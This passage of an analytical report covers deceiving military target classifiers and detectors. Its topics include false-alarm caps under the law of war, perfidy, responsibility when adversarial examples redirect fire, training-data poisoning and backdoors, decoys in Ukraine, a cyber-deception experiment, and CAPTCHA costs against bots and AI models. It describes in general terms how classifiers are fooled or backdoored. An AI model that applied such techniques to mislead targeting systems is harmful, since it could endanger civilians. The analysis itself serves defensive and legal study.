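The last row is hard to apply. The defender needs thousands of labeled examples rated at 99.8 percent to check that 998 in 1,000 of them are threats. Even after that check, an attacker who imitates harmless objects will make the rating wrong.

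### A cap instead of a price

In Neyman-Pearson classification, the defender caps the false-alarm rate and picks the rule that misses the fewest threats within that cap. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed that the best such rule flags an object when its features are sufficiently more likely among threats than among harmless objects. Cost-sensitive classification uses the same ratio of likelihoods but sets the cut-off differently. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review, notes that the cost-sensitive approach requires known costs and does not explicitly keep false alarms below a chosen level.

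Suppose a classifier's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for civilian objects and 3 for military ones. If at most 1 percent of civilian objects may be classified as military, the cut-off is 2.33 and the defender detects 75 percent of military objects.

In practice, the defender has to estimate the cut-off from data. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets and chose the lowest cut-off that kept false alarms in each one at or below 5 percent. About half of the resulting classifiers had a true false-alarm rate above 5 percent. Their remedy is to set aside n harmless objects, sort their scores and use the kth lowest score as the cut-off. The probability that the true rate exceeds the cap α is then at most

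Σ (from j = k to n) of [n! / (j!(n − j)!)] (1 − α)^j α^(n − j).

The defender chooses the smallest k that brings this probability below a tolerance, such as 5 percent. The probability is lowest when the cut-off is the highest score, where it equals (1 − α)ⁿ. At a 5 percent tolerance, the defender therefore needs at least 299 harmless examples for a 1 percent cap, as in the ambulance test, and 2,995 for a 0.1 percent cap.

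The guarantee assumes that future harmless objects resemble the sample. An enemy that repaints only its own trucks doesn't violate this assumption, because the cap applies only to harmless objects. But civilians may change how they look and move during a war, for instance by fleeing in convoys.

### What Additional Protocol I requires

Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, contains the duty to review new weapons and most of the other rules that bear on this choice. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in its casebook that parallel customary rules apply in both international and internal conflicts. The Protocol calls any act of violence against the adversary an "attack", but "strike" is clearer here because "attacker" already means the side that alters its data.

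The principle of distinction allows strikes only against combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Sassòli and Cameron explain that the Protocol defines civilian objects as everything that is not a military objective. A classifier's "harmless" class therefore has no fixed contents, and no test set can represent all of it.

Article 50 requires a party to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption.

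The rule of proportionality prohibits a strike if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify the target and canceling a strike if the target turns out not to be military. Article 58 requires each side to protect the civilians under its control from the effects of strikes.

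The Protocol sets no numerical error rate. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, notes that the law does not require perfect systems but does require best efforts to follow its rules and spare civilians. A 1 percent cap is therefore not a legal limit, and meeting it does not guarantee compliance with the law.

### Whether to put a price on lives

The argument for setting an explicit penalty for false alarms is that any cap on the false-alarm rate already implies one. If half of the objects in the example are military, a defender with a 1 percent cap behaves as if the penalty were about 23, and one with a 0.1 percent cap as if it were about 235. Stating the penalty openly lets commanders and lawyers argue about it and apply it consistently.

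The main objection to using a penalty for false alarms is that a more valuable target then justifies more risk to civilians. Suppose the penalty is 100, but the target is so important that a hit is worth 1,000 and a miss −1,000. The probability required for a strike falls to just under 5 percent, so the defender would strike a vehicle that is 95 percent likely to be civilian. Proportionality involves weighing civilian harm against military advantage, but only harm incidental to a strike on a military target. It doesn't permit a strike on a vehicle that is probably civilian, however valuable the target would be if it were military.

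A cap fits the principle of distinction better, because it doesn't loosen when the target becomes more valuable. But it limits an average error rate, while the presumption of civilian status applies to each person or object. If only 1 in 100 vehicles on a road is military, a classifier held to a 1 percent cap flags 75 military vehicles and 99 civilian ones out of every 10,000, so more than half of the flagged vehicles are civilian. The choice of cap can also be arbitrary. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes the usual 5 percent limit in statistical tests as a longstanding convention.

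The best fit with the law of war is probably a cap combined with a minimum probability that each object is military, neither of which depends on the target's value. The defender could then use the weights it gives to different errors to choose among the rules that meet both conditions. It would miss many more military objects as a result. On the road where 1 in 100 vehicles is military, requiring a probability of 98 percent would reduce detection from 75 to 9 percent.

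### Why restraint rewards imitation

The table shows what happens in the example if the attacker can make military objects look more civilian and lower their scores by 1.

| Cap on false alarms | Cut-off | Detection without disguise | Detection with disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 96% | 76% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 75% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% | 14% |

The disguise reduces detection by only 2 percentage points against a defender willing to flag half of all civilian objects, but by 38 points against one that caps this share at 1 percent. If using the disguise is as bad for the attacker as losing a tenth of its vehicles, it is worthwhile only against the defenders in the last three rows. A law-abiding defender's known restraint therefore makes imitating civilians attractive. The benefit is smaller, at 33 points, when the cap is 0.1 percent, because more than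 half of the undisguised vehicles already escape detection.

The defender can't recover these detections by moving its cut-off. To detect 75 percent of the disguised vehicles, it would have to flag 9 percent of civilian objects, which is above the cap.

If false alarms carried a penalty instead of a cap on their rate, the enemy's disguises would change the risk to civilians. If half of all objects are military and the penalty is 10, a defender that expects disguises lowers its cut-off from 2.07 to 1.85, which raises its false-alarm rate from 1.9 to 3.2 percent. With a penalty of 100, the defender raises its cut-off, because a high score has become weaker evidence of a threat. A cap keeps the false-alarm rate the same whether or not the defender expects disguises.

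### Ruses and perfidy

The Protocol prohibits some kinds of imitation, which makes them less attractive to the attacker. Article 37 defines perfidy as killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by leading it to believe that the law requires it to protect someone, with the intent to betray that belief. An example is pretending to be a civilian to get close and open fire. The article permits ruses, such as camouflage and decoys. Zebra stripes on a truck are a ruse because they do not suggest that the truck is legally protected.

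Marking a military truck with a red cross to protect it from attack violates Article 38, which prohibits improper use of the emblem whether or not anyone is harmed. The law is less clear about painting the truck in civilian colors only so that it passes unnoticed. Article 37 covers this only if the deception leads to death, injury or capture.

A patch on a uniform might make a classifier return the label "civilian" while any person would still see a soldier. Kwik prefers the view that this is not perfidy, because Article 37 concerns the confidence of a human being and a machine cannot be fooled in that sense. The case for perfidy is stronger if a human operator cancels a strike because of the false label, or if the attacker deliberately chose "civilian" instead of accepting any label other than "soldier".

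If Kwik is right, the ban on perfidy covers fewer disguises as the defender automates more of its decisions. A defender that keeps a person involved in those decisions would then have better legal protection against imitation.

Another countermeasure could make a weapon detect dozens of civilians who aren't there, so that it cancels a strike as disproportionate. Kwik's first instinct is that this is not human shielding, because no civilians are in danger, but he accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

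### Who is responsible when fire is redirected

Some countermeasures endanger civilians. Kwik notes that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a plastic turtle in 2017 that Google's image classifier labeled a rifle. An army could use the same technique to make its enemy's weapon classify handbags near a market as rifles and fire at shoppers instead of soldiers.

Normally the side whose weapon fires must verify the target and weigh the harm to civilians. Kwik argues that these duties can pass to the side that uses the countermeasure, depending on what that side intends and can foresee.

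| What the attacker tries to cause | Does the attacker take on the duties of a striking side? |
|---|---|
| Strikes on the defender's own forces | Yes |
| Strikes on civilians | Yes, and the strike is unlawful |
| Wasted shots, whatever they hit | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Errors of any kind | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Failure to detect the attacker's forces | Generally no |

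The third row goes further than the Oslo Manual of 2020, a nonbinding statement by a group of experts. According to Kwik, the manual transfers the duties to the attacker if it intends indiscriminate strikes, but not if it only foresees them. Kwik objects that people often can't see these patterns, so even a careful defender may not discover one before its weapon fires. If the duties did not pass to the attacker, it would not have to consider whether the harm to civilians was excessive.

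William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, takes a narrower view in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026). A state that takes complete control of an enemy weapon and uses it to cause harm has probably become the attacker. If the state merely deflects the weapon without choosing a new target, responsibility probably stays with the side that fired. Boothby expects many cases in between to be difficult.

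Kwik's test protects civilians better in the market example, because the army that planted the false rifles is the side that knows about them. The test is harder to apply when the harm comes much later, because an army that poisons training data may not know where or when its enemy will use the classifier. With a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted during training, the attacker can choose when the error happens, so the harm is easier to foresee.

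The defender still has its own duties even if the attacker has broken the law. It must monitor its weapons and check that they are still reliable enough to use. Kwik limits this responsibility to countermeasures that the defender could foresee and identify.

### Protecting some classes more than others

Standard adversarial training treats all errors as equally harmful. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) instead assigns a cost to each combination of true class and wrong label. An input counts as robust if no change within the attacker's budget can cause a costly error.

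Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, applied this idea to larger networks. Their classifier labels many copies of an input with random noise added and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the share of copies with the correct label, p_B the share with the most common costly label, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. No change smaller than

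(σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can cause a costly error, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and a classifier labels noisy copies of an ambulance "ambulance" 70 percent of the time, "bus" 25 percent and "military truck" 5 percent. The guaranteed distance is 0.30 if every error counts, but 0.54 if only "military truck" does. The defender gets the larger distance without changing the network.

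Xin and colleagues also trained networks to increase this distance for the more serious errors. On images of skin lesions, they treated labeling a malignant lesion benign as ten times as serious as the reverse. The share of malignant lesions with guaranteed protection at a budget of 0.5 rose from 21.1 percent, with the best method that treated all errors alike, to 34.4 percent, and overall accuracy stayed at about 83 percent. Even without an attack, however, the network found only 41.3 percent of the malignant lesions.

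Adversarial training can also vary by class. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes methods that give each class its own loss weight and margin, mainly to make robustness more even across classes. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) adds a penalty for pairs of classes that the network often confuses under attack. A weapons developer could use the same controls to make it especially hard for an attacker to get an ambulance classified as a "military truck".

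This would help against the false rifles at the market, but it could make imitation easier. If the classifier labels everything close to an ambulance as an ambulance, a military truck needs a less exact disguise.

### Human review

A classifier can also leave uncertain cases to people. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, use two cut-offs and refer any object that scores between them for further assessment. They cap both false alarms and misses, counting only the objects they do not refer. Their method chooses the cut-offs from labeled data so that both caps hold with high probability.

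In the example, cut-offs of 0.55 and 2.45 keep both error rates at 1 percent among the objects the classifier decides, and send 28 percent of objects to reviewers. If the attacker then lowers its scores by 1, reviewers receive 60 percent of the military objects, and the classifier mislabels 18 percent of the rest. Rava and Gang's guarantee allows for changes in how common each class is, but not in how a class looks.

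Reviewers help most when they have evidence the classifier lacks or aren't fooled by the same disguise. A person would recognize the plastic turtle immediately, but might not recognize a soldier in a civilian truck. On the road where the classifier flags 75 military and 99 civilian vehicles, suppose reviewers independently catch 90 percent of the false alarms and wrongly clear 10 percent of the military vehicles. About 13 percent of the vehicles they approve for a strike would still be civilian.

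Review also takes time. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, note that autonomy is widely accepted in purely defensive systems that shoot down incoming weapons, because these systems can react faster than people to protect inhabited areas. A drone hunting for trucks usually has more time, and its possible victims include the people in the trucks. If reviewers can't keep up, a cautious defender has to leave alone any vehicle still awaiting a decision, which gives the attacker another reason to send many borderline vehicles.

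## Hypergames and deception when the sides misread the game

A crew can disguise its truck only against the detectors it knows about. In most of the models so far, both sides knew every option open to the other. Even a defender unsure of the attacker's payoffs could list the possibilities. In 1977 Bennett introduced hypergames, in which the players hold different beliefs about which game they are playing. *Hypergames 101* points out that a player can be in a hypergame without knowing it, because its own version looks like an ordinary game.

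### Each side's version of the game

Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, define a hypergame as a set of players N with one game for each of them:

H = (N, {G₁, …, Gₙ}).

Gᵢ is the game as player i sees it, including who is playing, what each player can do and which outcomes each prefers. It may omit a real option or include one that doesn't exist.

Hypergames have levels of awareness. At level 0, all players see the same game. At level 1, the players see different games and nobody realizes it. At level 2, at least one player knows that others may see a different game. At level 3, a player also considers what its opponent believes about other players' views. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at level 3 because people seldom reason further.

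In 1979 Bennett and Dando applied hypergame analysis to the fall of France in 1940. German armor came through the Ardennes, which French planners had not treated as a serious option. Hypergame theorists call such a result strategic surprise.

Bayesian games also deal with uncertainty, but in the standard version the players share a list of possible situations and the probability of each. A crew in a Bayesian game might think there is a 10 percent chance that the defender has a shape detector, and plan for it. In a hypergame, the crew may never have thought of a shape detector. A Bayesian model can imitate this by giving the two sides different probabilities and setting some to zero, but many results about Bayesian games depend on shared probabilities.

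### A detector the attacker doesn't know about

Suppose the attacker in the two-detector game knows about the thermal detector, A, but not the shape detector, B. It insulates every vehicle and expects the defender to detect 20 percent of them. The defender knows this and runs B, which detects 90 percent. If the attacker knew about both detectors, the equilibrium detection rate would be 60.8 percent, so the defender detects about 29 more vehicles in every 100 because the attacker doesn't know about B.

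Trencsenyi and colleagues call a pair of strategies a hypergame Nash equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every player's version of the game. Running B against insulated vehicles can't be one, because the attacker's version doesn't include B. Each side is doing what it thinks best, but the attacker's losses don't match what it expected.

A false belief can last if nothing contradicts it. An attacker may keep its trucks at home because it wrongly believes the defender has a radar that can detect them under any disguise, and so never learn that it is wrong. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each side responds as well as it can given its beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them.

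The defender may also be wrong about what the attacker knows. In 2000 Vane proposed judging a strategy by its hypergame expected utility,

(1 − g) × (payoff if the player's beliefs are right) + g × (worst-case payoff),

where g is the player's fear of being outguessed. Always running B detects 90 percent of vehicles if the attacker is unaware of it and 40 percent in the worst case, which gives 0.9 − 0.5g. The equilibrium mixture guarantees 0.608. The defender should therefore take advantage of the attacker's supposed ignorance unless g is above about 58 percent.

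### How a secret wears out

Each detection gives the attacker a reason to doubt its version of the game. Suppose it starts with a 1 percent suspicion that the defender has a hidden shape detector and always runs it. An insulated vehicle is 4.5 times as likely to be detected if this is true (0.9 against 0.2), so every detection multiplies the odds by 4.5. After three in a row, the odds are

(0.01/0.99) × 4.5³ = 0.92,

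which is a probability of about 48 percent. A fourth detection raises it to 81 percent. The attacker does better with panels than with insulation once the probability passes 58 percent, so it should switch after the fourth detection. An attacker that gives the hidden detector a probability of exactly zero would never switch by this calculation, even though three detections in a row have a chance of less than 1 percent if only the thermal detector exists.

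The defender therefore has to decide whether to use the secret now or save it. Suppose n vehicles are coming tonight and m more will come later. Running B tonight instead of A raises detection by 0.7 per vehicle. If this exposes B, detection later falls from 0.9 to 0.608, a loss of 0.292 per vehicle. Let e be the probability that using B exposes it, and s the probability that the secret would otherwise last until the later vehicles arrive. The defender should use B tonight if

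0.7n > e × s × 0.292m.

Suppose there are 10 vehicles tonight and 40 later, and using the shape detector tonight is certain to reveal it to the attacker. The defender then gains 7 detections now but risks losing 11.7 later, so it should wait only if the detector has more than a 60 percent chance of staying secret until then. The risk is fairly small because the detector remains useful after the attacker learns about it. A method that stops working once it is known would be worth saving for longer.

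The defender can also use B sparingly. If it runs B for one vehicle in ten, chosen at random, detection of insulated vehicles rises only from 20 to 27 percent, which the attacker could easily mistake for bad luck. Even an attacker that knows exactly what pattern to look for needs about 320 vehicles on average to go from a 1 percent suspicion to 50 percent, compared with about 4 if B always runs. By then the defender has made about 23 extra detections instead of 3, because the extra detections per vehicle grow in proportion to how often the defender uses B, while the evidence from each vehicle grows roughly with the square of that rate. But 320 vehicles may take months to arrive, and a spy or a captured drone could reveal the secret sooner. Trencsenyi and colleagues list a 2024 model by Udupa and colleagues of how to reveal sensors for the greatest surprise.

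*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that faced a similar choice at Pokrovsk in January 2025. The unit knew that Russian forces were listening to its radio but didn't know who held a certain trench. Maurin radioed the command center, pretending to be in the trench and asking for help. Two minutes later, a drone camera showed two soldiers and an apparent prisoner coming out to check the trench, which revealed that the Russians held it. The unit reused the trick in later fighting, although each use gave the Russians another chance to notice that the calls were fake.

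### Decoys that work even when the enemy knows about them

In a signaling game, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver acts on what the sender shows it. Here the sender is an army that sets out real rocket launchers and decoys, and the receiver is the army that searches for them. Launchers and decoys look different at a separating equilibrium and the same at a pooling equilibrium.

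Suppose the searching army strikes launchers with warm engines and ignores cold ones. The owner can put heaters in its decoys to make the enemy waste missiles, or let its real engines cool so that they pass as decoys. The difference in temperature therefore remains informative only if

- making a decoy look real costs at least as much as a wasted enemy missile is worth to the owner, and
- making a launcher look like a decoy costs at least as much as protecting the launcher is worth.

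A heater is cheap, so a searcher soon can't use a warm engine to tell a real launcher from a decoy. A wooden decoy can't easily imitate firing rockets, but a real launcher can pass as a decoy by holding its fire, although it is useless while it does so. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would not be enough and that decoys would have to imitate a real aircraft's "pattern of life", according to The War Zone.

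Once the two look the same, the searching army should strike as long as

(1 − d)V > c,

where d is the share of decoys, V is the value of destroying a launcher and c is the cost of a missile. If V is ten times c, it should keep striking until there are nine decoys for every launcher. With three decoys per launcher, it uses four missiles for each launcher it hits. Nobody has to hold a false belief for this to work. The searching army may know exactly how many decoys there are, as long as it can't tell which ones they are.

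Russia's decoy drones come close to this model. Maurin describes foam and plywood drones that carry a lens to make their radar signature resemble that of an armed drone. According to media reports, half of the drones in Russian swarms are decoys. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Ukraine responded partly by lowering c, with an interceptor drone that costs $2,500. If stopping an armed drone prevents $100,000 in damage (an invented figure), that interceptor pays for itself even when only 1 target in 40 is armed.

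In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described a different method, in which Russian forces placed easily visible dummy launchers near real ones that were much better hidden. The method depends on drone crews not knowing about it, because a crew that recognizes the dummy has a reason to search nearby.

### What officials said and what the evidence shows

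In 2022 Ukraine used wooden decoys of US rocket launchers, including HIMARS. An anonymous senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post (in a report carried by the Press Herald) that the decoys had drawn at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks. The newspaper reviewed photographs of the decoys but did not describe any evidence of the strikes. A US diplomat said Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS than the 16 the United States had sent. That claim is consistent with the official's account, but Russia may simply have exaggerated.

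The evidence that Russia put tires on its bombers to confuse computer vision is weaker than the headlines suggest. The War Zone reported that a US official had confirmed this purpose at a CSIS event, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*. In the transcript, the official, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called tires on a plane's wings a "classic unclassified example" of something that confuses many computer-vision models. Moore did not mention Russia in that remark or cite a test or a strike.

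DroneXL (2024) reported that by October 2024, Tu-95 bombers at Russia's Olenya air base had up to 20 tires on each wing. Ukrainian drones attacked Olenya and three other bases on June 1, 2025. The Insider's *Caught in the "Spiderweb"* (2025) says that tires were almost the only protection the bombers had. According to the article, the most credible estimate is that the attack put 12 to 14 strategic bombers out of service, at least temporarily. Ukraine's security service claimed 41 aircraft of all types.

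The attack doesn't prove that tires fail against classifiers, because a pilot who steers a drone by its camera can recognize a bomber with tires on it. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) mentions reports that Ukraine also used AI, trained on old Russian planes in museums, to aim at weak spots. Hits guided by that AI would be evidence that the tires don't fool classifiers, but it isn't publicly known which hits, if any, depended on it.

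### Who is mistaken when a classifier errs

A hypergame describes players with beliefs, but a classifier has no beliefs about the enemy. If it fails to flag a striped truck, the mistaken players are the designers, who expected military trucks to look like the training images, and the operators, who took the lack of an alert to mean that the road was clear.

This affects how long a deception works. A crew becomes suspicious after a few detections, but a classifier that has missed a thousand striped trucks gives the next one the same score. The deception works until a person notices the misses and changes the training data.

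Designers may also have good reasons for leaving a gap. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told Chapple that a detector trained on military buses should not extend its label to school buses. A narrow category protects school buses, but it also makes it easier to paint a military vehicle so that the detector misses it.

A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defense technology program, told Chapple that a person authorizes every drone strike. This authorization can prevent strikes on false alarms, but it doesn't reduce missed detections unless operators also search the video themselves.

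### The Tularosa study

Controlled experiments on deception are more common in computer security than in battlefield recognition. In the Tularosa study, professional security testers spent a day trying to break into a simulated company network. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analyzed the results of 123 of them in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*. The testers were the classifiers in this study, because they had to tell real computers from decoys.

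Every network had 50 real computers, and some also had 50 decoys that answered scans like real computers but could not be broken into. The researchers warned some participants that there might be deception on the network. The table shows averages per participant. EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows that would have worked on several of the real computers.

| Group | Participants | Successful break-ins reported | Alerts for EternalBlue attacks on real computers |
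|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

The decoys significantly reduced both figures. In the groups with decoys, 52 percent of the commands that named a specific computer named a decoy, and every participant set off a decoy's alarm before reporting a successful break-in on a real computer.

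Warning the intruders did not make the decoys less effective. Warned participants set off the first alarm after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the others, apparently because they went looking for the deception. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real computers for fakes. This fits the signaling model, in which decoys that look real waste the searcher's effort even if the searcher knows that decoys are present.

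A false warning of deception had no statistically significant effect on its own, though some participants blamed their failures on deception that didn't exist. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that the simulated network was too tidy, and that a real one has more oddities that could raise suspicion.

The participants had one day for a task that most said usually takes a week or more, and they faced no consequences for being caught. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also tested many measures and left out nonsignificant pairwise comparisons, so any single result is less certain than the overall pattern.

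### Making hypergames testable

The main objection to hypergames is that they can explain any outcome after the fact, so no outcome could prove the explanation wrong. If the attacker in the two-detector game insulates its vehicles, an analyst can say it believed there was only a thermal detector. If it uses panels, the analyst can say it believed there was only a shape detector, and if it uses no disguise, that it believed there were no detectors.

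The field's history partly supports the objection. Trencsenyi and colleagues report that the early applications were all retrospective or hypothetical, though Bennett and colleagues tried the method during a shipping crisis in 1981. Newer work is more practical. The survey, updated in April 2026, includes 49 models that could guide a player's decisions, and cybersecurity is their most common subject. All six cybersecurity models from 2025 and 2026 use Vane's expected utility, and they include methods for placing decoys and for estimating how an attack would affect a mission. Researchers tested them mostly in simulations, where the modeler also chooses what the attacker believes.

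A real test of a hypergame model would have to establish what the players believe before they act, using evidence other than their choices. In a war, that evidence could come from intercepted messages or captured planning documents. In an experiment, researchers can control what participants know, as they did in the Tularosa study.

Researchers could test the two-detector game in an experiment by telling a random half of the attackers about the shape detector and asking everyone before each trip how likely they think a hidden detector is. The hypergame predicts that the uninformed attackers will insulate every vehicle at first, and that those who start out thinking there is a 1 percent chance of a hidden detector will switch to panels after about four detections in a row. The informed attackers should insulate about 42 percent of their vehicles from the start. If both groups behaved alike,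 the difference in their beliefs would not explain their behavior.

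## CAPTCHAs and bot detection as evidence on raising the attacker's costs

A defender that can't stop every attack may still be able to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, a strategy known as cost imposition. Suppose an attempt costs the attacker c, succeeds with probability p and is worth V if it succeeds. On average, the attacker loses money if

pV < c.

The defender can lower p by detecting more attempts, lower V by limiting what a successful attacker can do, or raise c, which includes the manipulation cost in the formal models. These numbers are rarely published, but researchers have measured several of them for CAPTCHAs.

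A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") is a short task that a website uses to separate people from bots, which are programs that visit websites automatically. The website is the defender and the bot's operator is the attacker. Rejecting a person is a false alarm, and admitting a bot is a miss. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the premise as economic, because the task should take a person little effort but be expensive to solve with software.

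CAPTCHAs are a long natural experiment in raising attackers' costs. Websites have used them for more than 20 years and changed the puzzles several times, while attackers have bought solutions at advertised prices. But there is no control group, so nobody knows how much abuse the same websites would have suffered without CAPTCHAs.

### The price of a solution in 2010

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs for customers. They sent a CAPTCHA to each of eight services every five minutes for about five months. The images came from 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA, which supplies CAPTCHAs to other sites. The services charged $1 to $20 per 1,000 solutions, and the median response took 14 seconds. At seven of the eight, 86 to 90 percent of the answers were correct.

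Workers' pay fell from as much as $10 per 1,000 solutions in 2007 to about $0.75 in 2010, as the services recruited in countries with lower wages. At 12 seconds per CAPTCHA, 1,000 solutions take 3 hours and 20 minutes, so a worker paid $0.75 earned less than 25 cents an hour.

At the time, software was less competitive than paid workers at solving CAPTCHAs. The website produces new images that the attacker has to recognize, the reverse of most computer security contests, in which the attacker produces new variants for the defender to recognize. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a $10,000 program would have to solve 20 million CAPTCHAs before it became cheaper than workers paid $0.50 per 1,000. A website could change its images long before then. After a blog reported a program that solved some reCAPTCHA images in December 2009, the service had new images by late January.

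Human workers adapted more easily. When Microsoft introduced a CAPTCHA with photographs of cats and dogs, one service supported it within about five weeks and charged $4 per 1,000 solutions instead of its usual $2. The new design doubled the attacker's cost, but each solution still cost less than half a cent.

Whether such a small cost matters depends on what the attacker earns. Motoyama and colleagues used an earlier estimate that a spam message advertising drugs brings in about $0.00001 on average. If a CAPTCHA solution costs $0.001, a spammer has to send 100 messages from a new email account to recover that cost. If the email provider closes the account after 80 messages, the spammer loses money. The revenue figure comes from a single study of spam sent by a different route, so the real break-even point could be quite different.

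The calculation suggests using a CAPTCHA first and saving more expensive checks for accounts that approach the break-even point. Google was already doing something similar in 2010, requiring a code sent by text message when, for example, someone opened several accounts from one internet address. Motoyama and colleagues heard that Gmail accounts, which had typically sold for $8 per 1,000, had become hard to buy at any price.

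### What the same puzzle costs a user

At $1 per 1,000 solutions, each attempt costs the attacker $0.001. If an honest user spends ten seconds on the puzzle and values that time at $15 an hour, the cost to the user is

$15 × 10/3,600 = $0.042,

or about 40 times as much. Harder puzzles don't improve this ratio as long as attackers hire people, because a puzzle that takes twice as long takes both the user and the worker twice as long. The difference comes mainly from what an hour of each person's time costs.

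A CAPTCHA may be worthwhile even though it takes honest users' time. If 1,000 of them each lose 4 cents' worth of time, the benefit exceeds the loss when the CAPTCHA prevents more than $40 in damage. But the website receives most of the benefit and users bear most of the burden, so the website may use CAPTCHAs more often than its users would choose.

A direct fee would waste less than a CAPTCHA does. *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, treats a CAPTCHA as a fee of $0.002 and argues that most people in developed countries would happily pay that much to avoid the puzzles. The fee would be about a twentieth of the value of ten seconds of a user's time, and the attacker would pay the same as before. The obstacle is collecting tiny payments from people who may not have an account or a card.

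### People and bots in 2023

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 paid online participants solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds popular websites then used. The table compares the participants' results with the best published results for bots.

| Type of CAPTCHA | People's time | People's accuracy | Bots' time | Bots' accuracy |
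|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 s | 50–84% | Under 1 s | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |

The bots seem at least as good as people, but the bots' figures come from earlier papers that tested them under different conditions. For distorted text, human "accuracy" means how often participants agreed with each other. The table is therefore good evidence that software could solve these types of puzzle, but weaker evidence of how often bots got past a particular website in 2023.

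CAPTCHAs can also drive honest users away. In a follow-up test of abandonment, 174 of 574 participants quit before finishing, even though they would have been paid. Those who had to solve CAPTCHAs while filling in account forms were more than twice as likely to quit as those who only had to solve CAPTCHAs. The extra work of filling in the forms may explain part of this difference.

In *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) measured how long 3,625 users, who did not know about the study, spent on CAPTCHAs during real account creation and password recovery at the University of California, Irvine, over 13 months. The website used reCAPTCHAv2, which shows a checkbox and examines the visitor's behavior, then shows an image puzzle if the behavior looks suspicious. The checkbox took 1.85 seconds on average. Sessions with an image puzzle took 10.3 seconds, and the average over all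 sessions was 3.53 seconds. At $15 an hour, 3.53 seconds of a user's time is worth about $0.015, which is still 15 times the $0.001 the attacker pays.

About 20 percent of sessions led to an image puzzle, and 93 percent of the answers to these puzzles were correct. The users had all logged in to the university's network, so almost all of them were presumably human. The behavioral check therefore raised a false alarm in roughly one session in five.

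Searles, Prapty and Tsudik estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA since 2009, worth $6.1 billion at the US minimum wage. The estimate is rough because it assumes a constant 100 million CAPTCHAs a day, based on a 2010 report. They conclude that reCAPTCHAv2 provides no real security and that websites should stop using it. They make a strong case that reCAPTCHA takes up a lot of people's time, but their case against its security relies on demonstrations that bots can pass, which do not show how many attackers gave up because passing was too expensive.

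### AI agents and CAPTCHA makers in 2026

General-purpose AI models have changed the economics because an attacker no longer has to pay for a new program for each type of puzzle. In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from 2025 on 18 types of CAPTCHA. A successful solution cost less than 10 cents on the easier types and 10 to 100 times as much on the six hardest. They put the price of a human solution at 0.5 to 2 cents, so the models were not clearly cheaper than people even on the easier types. The human price is also higher than the lowest price in 2010, and would reduce the ratio of the user's cost to the attacker's from 40 to between 2 and 8.

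The defender could still respond. When Wang and colleagues redesigned one of the easy puzzles, the best models' success rate fell from more than 95 percent to zero.

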